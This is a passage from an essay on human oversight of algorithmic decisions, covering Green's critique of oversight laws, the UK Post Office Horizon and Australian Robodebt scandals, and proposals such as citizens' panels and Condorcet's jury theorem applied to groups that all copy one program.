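The main change is that an organisation can more often let the computer decide first and involve a human only if somebody asks. This is a weaker check for people who do not know that they can object, or are too ill or busy to do so, but it may produce more accurate decisions than a human review of every file. Suppose a program decides 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong, including 50 wrongful refusals. Forty of those 50 people appeal, and so do 60 people whom the program rightly refused. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time corrects 32 of the wrongful refusals and wrongly overturns 12 of the rightful ones, so the number of errors falls from 100 to 80. If the same reviewer had decided all 1,000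 claims again, there would have been 200 errors.

The numbers are invented, but the principle is plausible. People usually know their own circumstances, so their complaints lead the reviewer to the files most likely to be wrong. People can also provide information the computer lacks. The method misses the 50 people who wrongly received money, since they have no reason to complain.

Like Article 22, the British rules mainly serve legitimacy, but they give people weaker protection. Someone refused by a computer can still get a hearing, but has to ask for it, and the refusal may stand in the meantime.

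### Ben Green's objection

The American scholar Ben Green thinks that laws of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argued roughly as follows:

1. Governments allow agencies to use controversial algorithms on condition that a person oversees them.
2. People are mostly unable to do what this requires. They cannot reliably tell when an algorithm is wrong, and they often override it when it is right.
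3. So the condition does not prevent the harm it is supposed to prevent.
4. But it reassures the public, and it lets agencies and software companies blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

The bail study supports the second step, although the better judges show that the inability is not universal. Loomis's case fits the last step rather well. The scores came from a secret program that nobody had tested on the state's own population. The court could have barred judges from using them until somebody tested the program, but it gave judges a list of warnings and left the problem to them.

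Green would instead make institutions responsible before anyone uses the algorithm. An agency would have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and the public could review the agency's case and reject it. This would put the burden of proof on the people best able to meet it. Public review may be difficult if few citizens can follow the evidence, but they would need to understand only the test results, not the program.

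A defender of oversight can accept Green's evidence about accuracy and reply that oversight also serves to make the decision legitimate. On this view, a person facing jail is owed a hearing from somebody who can change the outcome and has to give reasons for it. Even a thorough review of COMPAS would not have given Loomis such a hearing.

I find the reply persuasive in principle, but it requires the official to be truly answerable, and the evidence about that is discouraging.

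The economist Albright studied bail judges who received a program's recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient made lenient decisions 30–40% more common. The results are consistent with judges expecting less blame for mistakes the program had recommended. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, adds that recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the predictions of risk stayed the same, so the judges were responding to more than new information.

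Making judges answer to voters may not help either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to normal soon afterwards. Some defendants therefore went to jail because of the election's timing, while misconduct hardly changed.

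A five-minute hearing before a judge who has already decided also gives a defendant little chance to be heard. A city that took the legitimacy reason seriously would have to pay for longer hearings and hold them before the judge decides. Adding 25 minutes to the hearing in each of the bail study's 37,855 cases would have taken about 4,600 hours a year, which would have required roughly three more full-time judges, as well as lawyers with time to prepare. Longer hearings might not reduce mistakes, because in the studies that compared clinicians with formulas, clinicians did worse relative to the formulas when they had interviewed the person.

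## Horizon and Robodebt: people judged by systems they could not question

Eric Loomis could read the facts that COMPAS used about him and correct any that were wrong, but many of the people who ran Britain's post offices could not do the same with the computer records that helped to convict them. In Australia, people received demands for benefit debts they did not owe. The faults in both systems were fairly simple, and some people in each country had understood them for years. The two cases therefore do not prove, as they first seem to, that citizens cannot understand the systems that govern matters vital to them.

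### How Horizon produced a shortfall

The state-owned Post Office relies on postmasters, who run branches under contract. In 1999 it began installing Horizon, an accounting system from a company now part of Fujitsu. Horizon recorded each transaction and worked out how much cash the branch should hold. The postmaster then counted the cash:

$$\text{shortfall} = (\text{opening cash} + \text{cash in} - \text{cash out}) - \text{cash counted}.$$

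Suppose a branch opens with £10,000, receives a £2,000 delivery of banknotes, takes £3,000 from customers and pays out £6,000. It should have £9,000, and it does. But if a software fault records the delivery twice, Horizon shows £11,000 and the postmaster seems to have lost £2,000. Recounting the cash does not remove the apparent shortfall, because the first count was correct.

The numbers are invented, but Horizon had many real faults. The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists 29 entries and says that five of them could not or did not affect branch accounts. One fault, named after a branch at Callendar Square in Falkirk, had effects from 2000 to 2010. A former postmaster, Latif, told the court that he had followed the usual steps to move £2,000 from one terminal to another and that the money had "disappeared" from the system. The Post Office replied, in essence, that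 this could not have happened if he had followed the procedure.

A case involving a much smaller sum shows how hard it was to prove such a fault. In October 2012 a customer at Lepton, in Yorkshire, paid a telephone bill of £76.09. According to the Post Office's management records, the postmaster then cancelled the payment, so the Post Office charged his branch that amount. He paid, but he denied cancelling anything and brought in a forensic accountant because he feared for his reputation. A Fujitsu engineer eventually checked the full record of what had happened at the counter and found that the postmaster was telling the truth. Few people would hire an accountant over £76.09, and if he had let the matter drop, nobody would have discovered the mistake.

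### From shortfall to conviction

The route from a false shortfall to a criminal record usually went something like this:

1. The Post Office told the postmaster that the loss was real and that the contract made her liable for it.
2. She could not register a dispute on Horizon, which had no button for one. Its designers had left it out deliberately.
3. She could pay the money herself, or she could declare that the missing cash was in the branch. The declaration kept the branch open, but it was false, and she knew it.
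4. Post Office investigators found the gap. In England and Wales the Post Office also brought the prosecution, so the organisation that claimed to have lost the money decided whether to charge her.
5. It often charged her with both theft and false accounting. Her lawyer would probably explain that theft was likely to mean prison, while a guilty plea to false accounting might not.

A loss that Horizon reported in error could therefore lead a postmaster to commit an offence. If she pleaded guilty to it, no court had to test whether the money had ever been missing.

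The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, estimated that UK courts had convicted about 1,000 people in cases based on Horizon evidence. Another 50 to 60 were prosecuted but not convicted. Thousands more lost their contracts or repaid money that had never gone missing, and about 10,000 people were eligible to claim compensation. Families attributed 13 suicides to the false shortfalls. Williams could not determine the cause of these deaths, but he did not rule out a real possibility of a connection.

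### The presumption that computers work

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not, as the Ministry of Justice explains in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Harris (2025), a lawyer writing about the ministry's plans, says the rule before 2000 was stricter, and courts could use computer evidence only if they were satisfied about how the computer had been operating. The newer rule makes practical sense because a trial would take much longer if prosecutors had to prove that every till and telephone exchange worked.

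According to EWI's *Call for evidence use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a defendant can rebut the presumption by showing only that the software may have been faulty, and whoever relies on it must then prove that it worked. But the evidence postmasters needed was mostly held by Fujitsu, their accuser's supplier, which had the fault reports and the best records of what had happened in each branch.

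There is also a statistical weakness in relying on a computer's general reliability. Imagine 10,000 branches that balance their accounts monthly, making 120,000 sets of accounts a year. Suppose a fault creates a false shortfall in one set in 2,000, and dishonesty creates a real one equally often. Leaving honest mistakes aside, there will be 60 of each. The system is right about 99.95% of the accounts, but half of the people with shortfalls are innocent. If $f$ is the rate of false shortfalls and $d$ the rate of dishonest ones, the chance that any particular shortfall is false is

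$$\frac{f}{f+d}.$$

A very reliable system can still provide weak evidence of theft if theft is also rare. Most postmasters had no history of crime, which should have made a software fault a more serious possibility in each case.

### What the High Court found

Postmasters had complained about false data almost as soon as Horizon arrived, but it took a lawsuit by about 555 claimants for their complaints to be upheld. Mr Justice Fraser gave the High Court's ruling on the software, *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), on 16 December 2019. He found that there was a material risk of Horizon producing errors in branch accounts, and that it had done so.

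The Post Office's computer expert had begun with the system's overall reliability and worked down towards individual cases, while the claimants' expert had begun with Fujitsu's own reports of particular faults. By the end of the trial the Post Office had to accept that there were many bugs, although it still disputed their effect. The Law Gazette reported that Fraser compared its denials to "maintaining that the earth is flat".

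Postmasters' own information was poor. They could print transaction logs for the previous 42 days, later 60, on paper till rolls. One Post Office witness used the size of the courtroom to show how long the roll from one busy day would be. Many causes of shortfalls also did not appear in the logs, because they lay in parts of the system that postmasters never saw.

Fujitsu's staff could add, change or delete transactions without the postmaster knowing. Horizon's chief architect confirmed that an added transaction would look like the postmaster's own. Staff used one especially powerful type of access 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, about once every working day. Most of this may have been ordinary repair work, but until July 2015 the logs recorded only when a user signed on and off, so nobody could reconstruct what the user had done in between.

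Horizon's audit store held much better evidence than the records the Post Office was using, although it sometimes had gaps and duplicate entries. It recorded the keys that people had pressed in each branch, and the engineer had used it to clear the postmaster at Lepton. The Post Office had to ask Fujitsu for this record, and Fujitsu charged hundreds of pounds for each request above a yearly allowance. The Post Office argued that consulting it before every correction would be disproportionate. The High Court agreed that routine corrections did not require it, but saw no sensible reason not to consult it when a postmaster disputed the figures, especially in a criminal case.

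During the false missile alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers doubted NORAD's screens because they did not match the satellite and radar data. The Post Office, by contrast, doubted the postmaster when Horizon's figures did not match the cash in the till. It could not simply assume that Horizon was wrong, because a theft would produce the same mismatch, but it could have consulted a third source before accusing anyone.

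### Quashing the convictions

By 2024 more than 100 people had won individual appeals. That May, Parliament passed an Act to overturn the remaining convictions together, without requiring each person to prove that Horizon had been wrong. Flinders, in *UK government risks ‘perpetuating’ Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals*, gives the intended number as about 900. A parliamentary committee later counted 611 convictions quashed under the Act, according to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026). At least some of the difference comes from people the government has been unable to reach. The committee found that 174 had not answered letters asking about their convictions, and a lawyer for the claimants thought that many were too frightened or mistrustful to reply.

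Compensation had reached about £1.44 billion by the end of January 2026, but 1,528 people were still waiting for an offer.

No such Act covers people convicted on evidence from Capture, an accounting program that some branches used before Horizon. Investigators concluded in 2024 that there was a reasonable likelihood Capture had also caused shortfalls. The government still wants those convicted to appeal individually, although they are unlikely to have kept papers for more than 25 years. Flinders reports 29 known cases and no conviction overturned so far. One of those convicted, Patricia Owen, received a suspended sentence for theft in 1998 and died in 2003. Ministers have a respectable reason to prefer that judges, not Parliament, decide who is innocent, but individual appeals take time, and some of the people convicted are old or have already died.

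In the first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report, published in July 2025, Williams found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could produce false losses. He was also satisfied that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the first version could go wrong. Yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". He left the supporting evidence for later volumes. In July 2026, he said he was still some months away from finishing the other five volumes, which he will publish together (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). There is therefore no full official account yet of who knew what.

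The presumption seems to have survived. The Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on it from January to April 2025, and in September 2026 still listed the call as closed, with no announced outcome. Probable Futures, an academic submission, argued that the burden of proof should move to prosecutors and software developers, and that prosecutors should treat the known errors of probabilistic systems, such as face recognition, as evidence that may help the defence.

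The ministry wants any reform to cover evidence that software, including AI, generates, but not evidence that a device merely records. Horizon shows that this line may be hard to draw. The Post Office could have said that its branch accounts merely recorded what people typed at the counter, but the dispute was about whether that was true.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian scheme, begun in 2015, to recover overpaid benefits. Australia calculates unemployment benefit by the fortnight, so a person who earns more in one fortnight receives less benefit for that fortnight. But the tax office's records usually showed only what an employer had paid over a longer period, often a year. The scheme divided that total evenly among the fortnights.

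Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, or A$2,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job, claims benefit for the second half and truthfully reports no earnings. For simplicity, suppose the benefit is A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
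| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on real income | none claimed | A$550 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | none claimed | A$100 |

She received A$550 each fortnight, and averaging makes it look as if she should have received A$100. Over 13 fortnights the false debt comes to

$$13 \times (550 - 100) = \text{A\$}5{,}850.$$

The yearly total is correct, so anyone who compared the program's figures with her tax record would find they agreed. But the program wrongly moves half her wages from months when she claimed no benefits into months when she had no wages. Averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but people who go on and off benefits are especially unlikely to do so.

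The department had compared tax and benefit records before, but an official normally looked into any difference and could ask the employer for payslips. Robodebt removed most of this work. It sent people letters asking them to explain the difference, sometimes for wages earned years earlier. If they did not reply, or could no longer find their payslips, the scheme used the average. The number of reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

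Before the government abandoned averaging, the scheme had claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method did not fit the law. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that an average could not prove a debt. His decision applied only to that case, and the department neither appealed it nor stopped using averages for everyone else. It conceded the point in the Federal Court only in November 2019.

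The government agreed to repay what it had collected and in 2020 settled a class action for a further A$112 million. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that the scheme had been unfair and unlawful, and that officials had misled others about its legality. In September 2025, after the claimants challenged the earlier settlement in light of the commission's evidence, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

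### Two kinds of opacity

A system is technically opaque if a competent person with full access cannot work out why it produced a result. It is institutionally opaque if somebody could work it out, but the people affected cannot get the records, or those who know the answer cannot or will not act on it. One test is whether an outside expert could explain the result after a month with every document. For Robodebt, the expert would need only one payslip and a calculator. Parts of Horizon, a large system, may have resembled Weizenbaum's programs that nobody understands, but engineers who looked into particular faults could often explain them.

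| | What they knew | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Postmasters | They had not taken the money | The audit records and fault reports |
| Some Fujitsu engineers | Horizon could produce false losses | A say in who was prosecuted |
| Benefit claimants | They had earned nothing while on benefit | Old payslips, and an official who had to look at them |
| Government lawyers | Averaging did not fit the law | The power to stop the scheme |
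| Carney | An average does not prove a debt | Authority beyond the case he was hearing |

The claim about understanding therefore seems mistaken for these two systems, or at least badly worded. People could have understood as much as they needed to if anyone had let them see the records. Toulmin distinguished arguments that officials never explain from those they never could explain, and Horizon and Robodebt relied almost entirely on the first sort.

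The postmasters' cases show a gap in the earlier example of Mrs Hale, who can spot the £90,000 at once and telephone the clerk. A postmaster could also tell that the computer was wrong, because she knew she was honest. But she did not know where the £2,000 had gone, and without the audit records she could offer only her word. A person who recognises a wrong answer can object, but to win against a powerful organisation they usually have to show how the error arose.

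Robodebt removed officials from most decisions, whereas a single Horizon prosecution might involve an auditor, an investigator, two sets of lawyers and a judge. They had the authority to stop the case, but most of them relied on the same figures from Horizon. A legal duty of human oversight would have added little unless it had also required someone to examine the records in the audit store.

Some people did have access and authority, however. If Williams is right, some senior people at the Post Office knew enough to doubt Horizon and could have paused the prosecutions. The department's leaders could have changed Robodebt after any of the warnings. Someone who meets the four conditions of a check is able to correct a mistake, but may not want to. If the Post Office had admitted one false shortfall, it would have had to reconsider many convictions. Accepting Carney's ruling would have meant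 that the department had to give up money the government expected to recover.

### Would better systems solve it?

An optimist could say that these were simply bad systems. Horizon needed fewer bugs, and Robodebt needed fortnightly wage records. Australian employers now report wages to the government every time they pay their staff, and with that information the woman in the example would never have received a letter. This is a strong objection, because people are best protected from false accusations when the system doesn't make them.

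A more accurate system can leave fewer people wronged even if, as critics usually reply, people defer to it more and its remaining mistakes are harder to correct. Suppose an old system makes 1,000 errors in 100,000 cases, and complaints correct 80% of them, leaving 200. A new system makes only 100 errors in the same number of cases, but officials trust it so much that complaints correct only 10%, leaving 90. Even if officials corrected none of the new system's errors, it would leave fewer people wronged than the old one as long as it made fewer than 200. And where complaints were already failing, as they were for most of Horizon's history, more deference could hardly have reduced the number of errors corrected.

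The reply also relies on the assumption that trust depends on performance. The Post Office defended Horizon for most of two decades while its supplier recorded repeated faults. An organisation can evidently defer to a faulty system, and a better one might only make it defer more sincerely.

A bigger danger is that a better system will be used on more people. If the new system in the example handled a million cases instead of 100,000, it would leave 900 people wronged instead of 90, and each of them would have a harder time being believed than before. Robodebt's fiftyfold increase in reviews was possible because no official had to look at each file. A government with a more accurate program would have an even better excuse to expand reviews without having officials check each one.

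Better technology could also make it easier to object. A program that reads months of audit records in a few minutes might have found the postmasters' missing money for less than Fujitsu charged to hand over the records, although the postmasters would still have needed a right to obtain them.

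## Proposals to spread judgement through society

A right to the audit records would have helped a postmaster only if she could find somebody to interpret them. In *Cybernation*, the American social scientist Donald Michael (1962) expected the whole public to be in this position within about twenty years. "Cybernation" was his word for automation and computers together. He gave a fuller argument than Snow had for the claim that a viable society needs widely spread judgement.

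### Michael's separate society

Michael thought governments would have to use computers because they had too much data to handle without them. The programs would forecast, for example, the likely results of a military strategy, and only people who knew the assumptions behind a forecast could judge its value. Even if reformers got everything they asked for, and opposition parties and private groups could use the government's data and programs and run rival systems, he thought most people would still be unable to say which program was better. In military policy, he wrote, secrecy kept the layman from "finding out what he probably would not be able to understand anyway".

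He expected a "small, almost separate, society" of people at home with advanced computers, some of whom would have trained from childhood as intensively as ballet dancers. Everyone else would be better educated than their parents and might know some calculus and nuclear physics, but could not follow the problems of government. He thought extra leisure would not help much, because people who lived for private recreation might lose interest in public affairs and accept a governing elite.

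So far this resembles Snow's forecast of a hard-working minority, which Snow was willing to accept. Michael was more worried because he distrusted the minority's judgement. People who work with computers, he argued, attend to the parts of a problem that a computer can process. Planners who studied how Americans might survive a nuclear attack had concentrated on what they could handle statistically and neglected how frightened survivors would behave and organise themselves. He also suspected that the work would attract people who were impatient with the slow and emotional ways of democracy. If he was right, the experts would tend to overlook the same things, and anyone who might notice the omissions would be outside the group and unable to argue with it.

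Michael considered education the obvious remedy but did not rely on it. Schools would have to guess what jobs and attitudes people would need twenty years later, and find teachers who already had those attitudes. He called it a hope that most people could learn enough to take a significant part in such a society, and added that "we have no evidence that it can be done". He also rejected a ban on new computers, because nearly all science had come to depend on them.

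His argument is strongest for military forecasts, where nobody sees the result until it is too late. It is weaker elsewhere because he assumed that citizens must choose between rival programs. The Australian woman with a false benefit debt could see from her payslips that the program in use was wrong, without comparing it to another.

### Teaching everyone to program

Ten months before Michael's report appeared, Alan Perlis, who ran the computing centre at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, told an audience at MIT that every university student should learn to program. In the version of the talk that Computers and Automation printed, he wanted scientists and engineers to start in their first year and arts students by their second. Each student had to write many programs, and he thought the course should share with mathematics and English the job of making students literate.

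Carnegie had already begun, and its students were among the first to learn how computers worked. Forty-six took the course in its first term and 200 more started the following spring, each writing about twenty programs. No group of instructors could mark the resulting 5,000 programs in sixteen weeks, so the computer acted as an expert system, marking the programs and keeping the grades.

Perlis's reasons were educational. He thought programming would teach students to build models, work confidently with large systems, and choose a good way to represent a problem. He also thought it would teach them to provide for every eventuality, however unlikely, a habit that would be useful to anyone checking an expert system. For example, a programmer must decide in advance what a benefits program does when an applicant leaves her income blank, even if hardly anyone does. Someone who has learned this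 habit may be quicker to ask how the program treats people who work for only half the year.

The political case came later, and Ted Nelson made it most loudly in *Computer Lib*, which he self-published in 1974. He told readers that they could and must understand computers immediately. He used the word "cybercrud" for using computers to put things over on people, as when a clerk says that the computer will not allow something. People programmed that restriction and could change it. A customer can learn this in a minute without writing any code.

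Programming has since become a common school subject. England's national curriculum has included it from age five since 2014. It is much harder to find evidence that this has given the public the understanding Nelson hoped for, and the cases in this debate suggest that such understanding would often have made little difference. Loomis needed the secret COMPAS weights, and the postmasters needed Fujitsu's records, more than they needed to know how to program.

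Perlis himself became less sure what universal computing education was for. In a 1981 talk included in the IEEE Computer Society's *Alan J. Perlis*, he recalled the early vision: "everyone would be literate in computers, but what is the goal?" He joked that half the passengers on any aeroplane were by then writing programs or reading about computing. He also predicted that computers would soon "sink beneath notice, like the electric motor", which describes well how most people now use them. People became familiar with computers because they no longer had to understand them, so their familiarity is poor evidence of understanding.

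Computing courses have produced many more people who can build and inspect such systems. This makes Michael's separate society larger and less separate, which is a gain, but the public as a whole is still far from able to follow the programs.

### Experts who argue in public

Most citizens cannot inspect a program, but they might still learn from watching experts disagree about it. The computer scientist Arbib (1978), in *Participation and Alienation in Large Democracies*, suggested that the programs used for planning should also show the public what the options were, and that people should be able to ask why officials had made a decision and which factors they had weighed. He accepted that a government has to educate its citizens about difficult issues, but argued that it must not be their only teacher, because education can become propaganda. He hoped computer networks would provide open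 forums for the government's opponents.

An open dispute requires access to records. Arbib reported that a Senate subcommittee had found 858 data banks in American federal agencies, 457 of which had no explicit legal authority. In most cases the people listed in them did not know about the records or could not see them. The Privacy Act of 1974 gave people a right to inspect and correct many federal records. Arbib thought this was a step in the right direction, but he noticed that the instructions for his tax return still allowed the government to pass his answers to other agencies.

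Disputes can make a question easier to follow, because each side has a motive to find the other's weakest assumption and explain it in plain words. This weakens the reply Michael would have made, that an audience gains nothing from a dispute it cannot follow. If Lindemann and Tizard had quarrelled in public, the question would soon have become how many bombs would land on target, and a journalist could have asked to see the photographs. The Horizon trial worked this way. Nobody had to understand all of the software to see that the bugs the Post Office finally admitted contradicted what it had told postmasters.

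A more serious objection is that experts can behave badly in public. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture given in Chile, the political scientist Robert Dahl (1985) quotes John Kemeny, a mathematician who had also spoken in the MIT series and had helped to invent the beginners' programming language BASIC. Kemeny later led the presidential commission on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. In that work he met distinguished scientists whose beliefs were almost religious, and who claimed certainty about things they knew to be only slight possibilities. He complained that on an emotional subject one can always find an expert to dispute even overwhelming evidence, and that the public then comes to distrust all experts.

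The High Court had ways to limit this in the Horizon case. It could make the parties hand over documents, lawyers could question the experts for days, and a judge had to decide and give reasons. A television debate has none of these. Open dispute therefore seems to need an audience with time to listen and the power to ask questions, and most citizens have neither.

### A thousand citizens for a year

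Dahl proposed to give a few citizens that time. He described the plan in a 1985 book, *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, and again in an article two years later. In Dahl (1987), in *Sketches for a Democratic Utopia*, it works like this:

- A lottery picks about a thousand citizens, whom he called a minipopulus, to serve for a year.
- They work on one important issue, such as nuclear waste, and meet by telecommunications rather than in one place. A separate minipopulus could decide which issues matter most.
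- A committee of scholars advises them. Professional associations and learned societies choose the scholars, so that the government cannot.
- At the end of the year the members rank the main alternatives.
- The government may reject their ranking, but it has to explain why.

The aim is to find out what the whole public would want if it knew as much as the panel does. A panel of 1,000 people is large enough for this, because the margin of error of a random sample of $n$ people is roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$, or about 3 percentage points for 1,000 people, compared with 16 for 40.

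Like Tizard, a minipopulus would have knowledge and time but no power to stop a decision, although the government would have to respond to it publicly. Dahl also worried that the scholars might become the real rulers, since they would describe the alternatives and estimate the results. As a partial safeguard, he proposed requiring them to cover any missing subject if enough citizens complained.

Several groups have since held smaller panels on artificial intelligence. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) describes a jury of 24 people, chosen to represent Ireland's population, who considered AI in healthcare between September and December 2024. An organisation of patients' groups, scientists and companies ran the jury, which made 25 recommendations, including strong legislation, based on the belief that AI in healthcare "should always work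 alongside humans".

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland met for a similar assembly, and 734 people answered a survey. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) presents the 20 proposals the residents agreed on. In the Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*, the organisers noted that people used AI heavily but were seriously worried about cyberattacks, faked videos and privacy. One would expect this if people find AI easy to use but hard to judge.

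An Irish parliamentary committee included a national citizens' assembly on AI among the 85 recommendations of its first report, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*. The committee repeated the request in a second report in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports that a one-day event in Edinburgh led to the same request, but its 99 participants were stakeholders, not a random sample.

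These panels show that ordinary people will give up their time to discuss AI and can agree on proposals, but not that the proposals are good. The Irish jury's main belief, for example, was that a human should stay beside the program. That is a reasonable demand if patients want somebody to answer to them, but the evidence on diagnosis and bail suggests that it may not make decisions more accurate. A panel is well placed to say what patients want from a hospital, but it cannot find out by discussion whether doctors' overrides help.

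### Why numbers can help

Some questions do have a right answer, and large groups can be surprisingly good at those. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out the conditions. Suppose $n$ people, with $n$ odd, vote on a question with two possible answers. Each is right with probability $p$, and their mistakes are independent, so that one person's error makes nobody else's more likely. The chance that the majority is right is

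$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Each term in the sum is the chance that exactly $k$ people are right. If each of three people is right 55% of the time, the chance that all three are right is $0.55^3$, or 16.6%. The chance that exactly two are right is $3 \times 0.55^2 \times 0.45$, or 40.8%. The majority is therefore right 57.5% of the time, slightly more often than any one member. The advantage grows with the size of the group:

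| Voters | Each right | Majority right |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3 citizens | 55% | 57% |
| 101 citizens | 55% | 84% |
| 1,001 citizens | 55% | 99.9% |
| 3 experts | 80% | 90% |
| 5 experts | 80% | 94% |

A thousand people who are each only a little better than a coin toss can be right more often than five good experts. This is probably the best argument that spreading judgement makes decisions better as well as fairer.

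Under the same formula, majority votes become less reliable as the group grows if each person is right slightly less than half the time. If each is right 45% of the time, the majority is right 16% of the time with 101 voters and almost never with 1,001. People can be wrong more often than right when a question is misleading. For example, most people might look at Robodebt's annual totals, see that they match the tax records, and vote that the debt is real.

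Independent judgements are also hard to find, because people read the same newspapers and talk to one another, and the members of a panel hear the same experts. Discussion lets people share facts that only one of them had, but it may also spread one confident member's mistake. A panel could reduce this danger by having members write down their answers before the discussion.

### When everyone asks the same program

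A computer can destroy independent judgement much more thoroughly than a newspaper can. If a program is right 90% of the time and everybody copies it, the group is right 90% of the time, whether it has three members or a million. When the program is wrong, everyone makes the same mistake, so there is no disagreement to prompt them to look again.

Small groups can still gain by copying the program. A group of 101 citizens who think for themselves is right 84% of the time, and would be right 90% of the time if they all copied it. Groups of more than about 160 become less accurate by copying, even though each member's accuracy rises from 55% to 90%. Each member of a larger group therefore has a good reason to use the program, but the group does worse when everyone uses it.

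It doesn't take many copiers. In a group of 1,001, suppose some people copy the program and the rest vote independently:

| People who copy | Majority right |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 94% |
| 200 | 90% |
| 1,001 | 90% |

If 200 people copy the program, the votes of the other 801 almost never change the result. On average 441 of them are right, but when the program is wrong, 501 would have to be right to outvote the copiers and the others who are mistaken. The group is therefore only as accurate as the program, although four-fifths of its members never looked at it.

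The figures are for independent voters with very poor judgement. If the 801 were right 70% of the time, they would nearly always outvote the copiers. People who can judge for themselves are therefore more valuable when others rely on a machine, but only if their judgement is reasonably good.

Experiments suggest that AI advice makes people's answers more alike. The inexperienced radiologists who saw ratings from a supposed AI were right about 80% of the time after a good suggestion and 20% after a bad one. If three of them voted, and each answer counted as simply right or wrong, their majority would be right about 90% of the time after a good suggestion but only 10% after a bad one. A hospital that added two more readers to guard against bad advice would therefore get worse results when the advice was bad.

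Writing experiments have found a similar effect. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Readers tended to rate their stories more highly, but the stories resembled one another more than those of writers who worked alone. Padmakumar and He (2024), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, asked people to write argumentative essays with different models. Essays became more alike with a model trained to follow instructions, but not with an earlier model without this training. The similarity came mainly from the model's sentences, while the sentences people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before.

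Neither writing experiment measured whether people reached the right answer, and both used models that are now old. A newer program might offer different arguments to different people, which would make a group's essays more varied. But if the program gave everyone the same false information, their votes would still share the error.

### Rule by the competent

If many citizens judge badly and copy one another, it may seem sensible to leave decisions to those who judge well, an arrangement Dahl called guardianship. Plato wanted philosophers to rule, Confucius held a similar view, and Lenin claimed that his party understood the laws of history. Dahl took the idea seriously and tested it on decisions about nuclear weapons, where he thought the case for it was strongest, because few subjects are so technical and none matters to more people. Guardians would need to know what is right and how the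 world works, and to want the public good more than their own.

He first pointed out that the main questions about nuclear weapons are moral. Experts can estimate how many civilians would die in an attack on military bases, but they have no special skill at deciding whether such an attack could ever be justified. Working on nuclear weapons every day may dull their sense of what is wrong.

Experts' technical knowledge also has gaps, because expertise is narrow and no science covers everything a policy touches. American planners put several warheads on each missile, although critics correctly predicted that the Soviet Union would do the same and make arms control harder. NORAD's warning centre still had no reliable emergency power supply in 1982. For years, according to the official responsible, no president could open the locked case that held the codes for ordering a nuclear attack, because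 only certain staff knew the combination. These were failures of common sense, and an outsider might well have caught them.

Dahl's most original point is about risk. In one experiment, people choose between two plans for fighting an epidemic that will otherwise kill 600 people. One plan saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the certain plan, but when the researchers describe the same plans by how many will die, most choose the gamble. Sophisticated people switch as readily as others.

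Even a perfectly consistent expert could not settle some choices. One defence policy might carry a 10% chance of a war that kills everybody, and another a 40% chance of a war that kills a quarter of the population. The expected number of deaths is the same. An expert may be the best person to estimate these percentages, but which risk to run depends on how much worse it is to lose everyone than to lose a quarter.

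A defender of guardianship could answer some of these objections today by proposing a computer as guardian. A program can contain some knowledge of every science, and its designers could make it treat risk consistently. But they would first have to choose the attitude to risk it would apply, which is the decision that no expert can make for everyone else.

Dahl's remaining objection, which applies to both people and programs, is that guardians would hold power permanently, whereas citizens who delegate power can take it back. Only a revolution could remove a bad guardian. He thought recent history showed that subordinates tell such rulers what they want to hear, and that nobody has found a satisfactory way to choose guardians or remove those who fail. He considered an imperfect dictatorship far worse than an imperfect democracy.

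This is a strong case against rulers whom nobody can dismiss, but a weaker one for spreading judgement widely, because a country could let experts decide nearly everything and still keep the power to replace them.

### A few judges or many

The main alternative to spreading judgement through society is to rely on only a few competent and independent people for each decision, with a public able to dismiss them. The jury table, in which three good experts do better than 101 weak voters, gives this arrangement some support, as does the radar committee of 1935.

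History also counts against the strongest version of the claim that judgement must be spread through society. More than sixty years after Michael's report, most citizens of rich democracies cannot follow the programs their governments use, much as he predicted, yet those democracies have survived. Luck may have helped, particularly with nuclear weapons, but a society evidently does not collapse as soon as most of its members cannot judge its machines.

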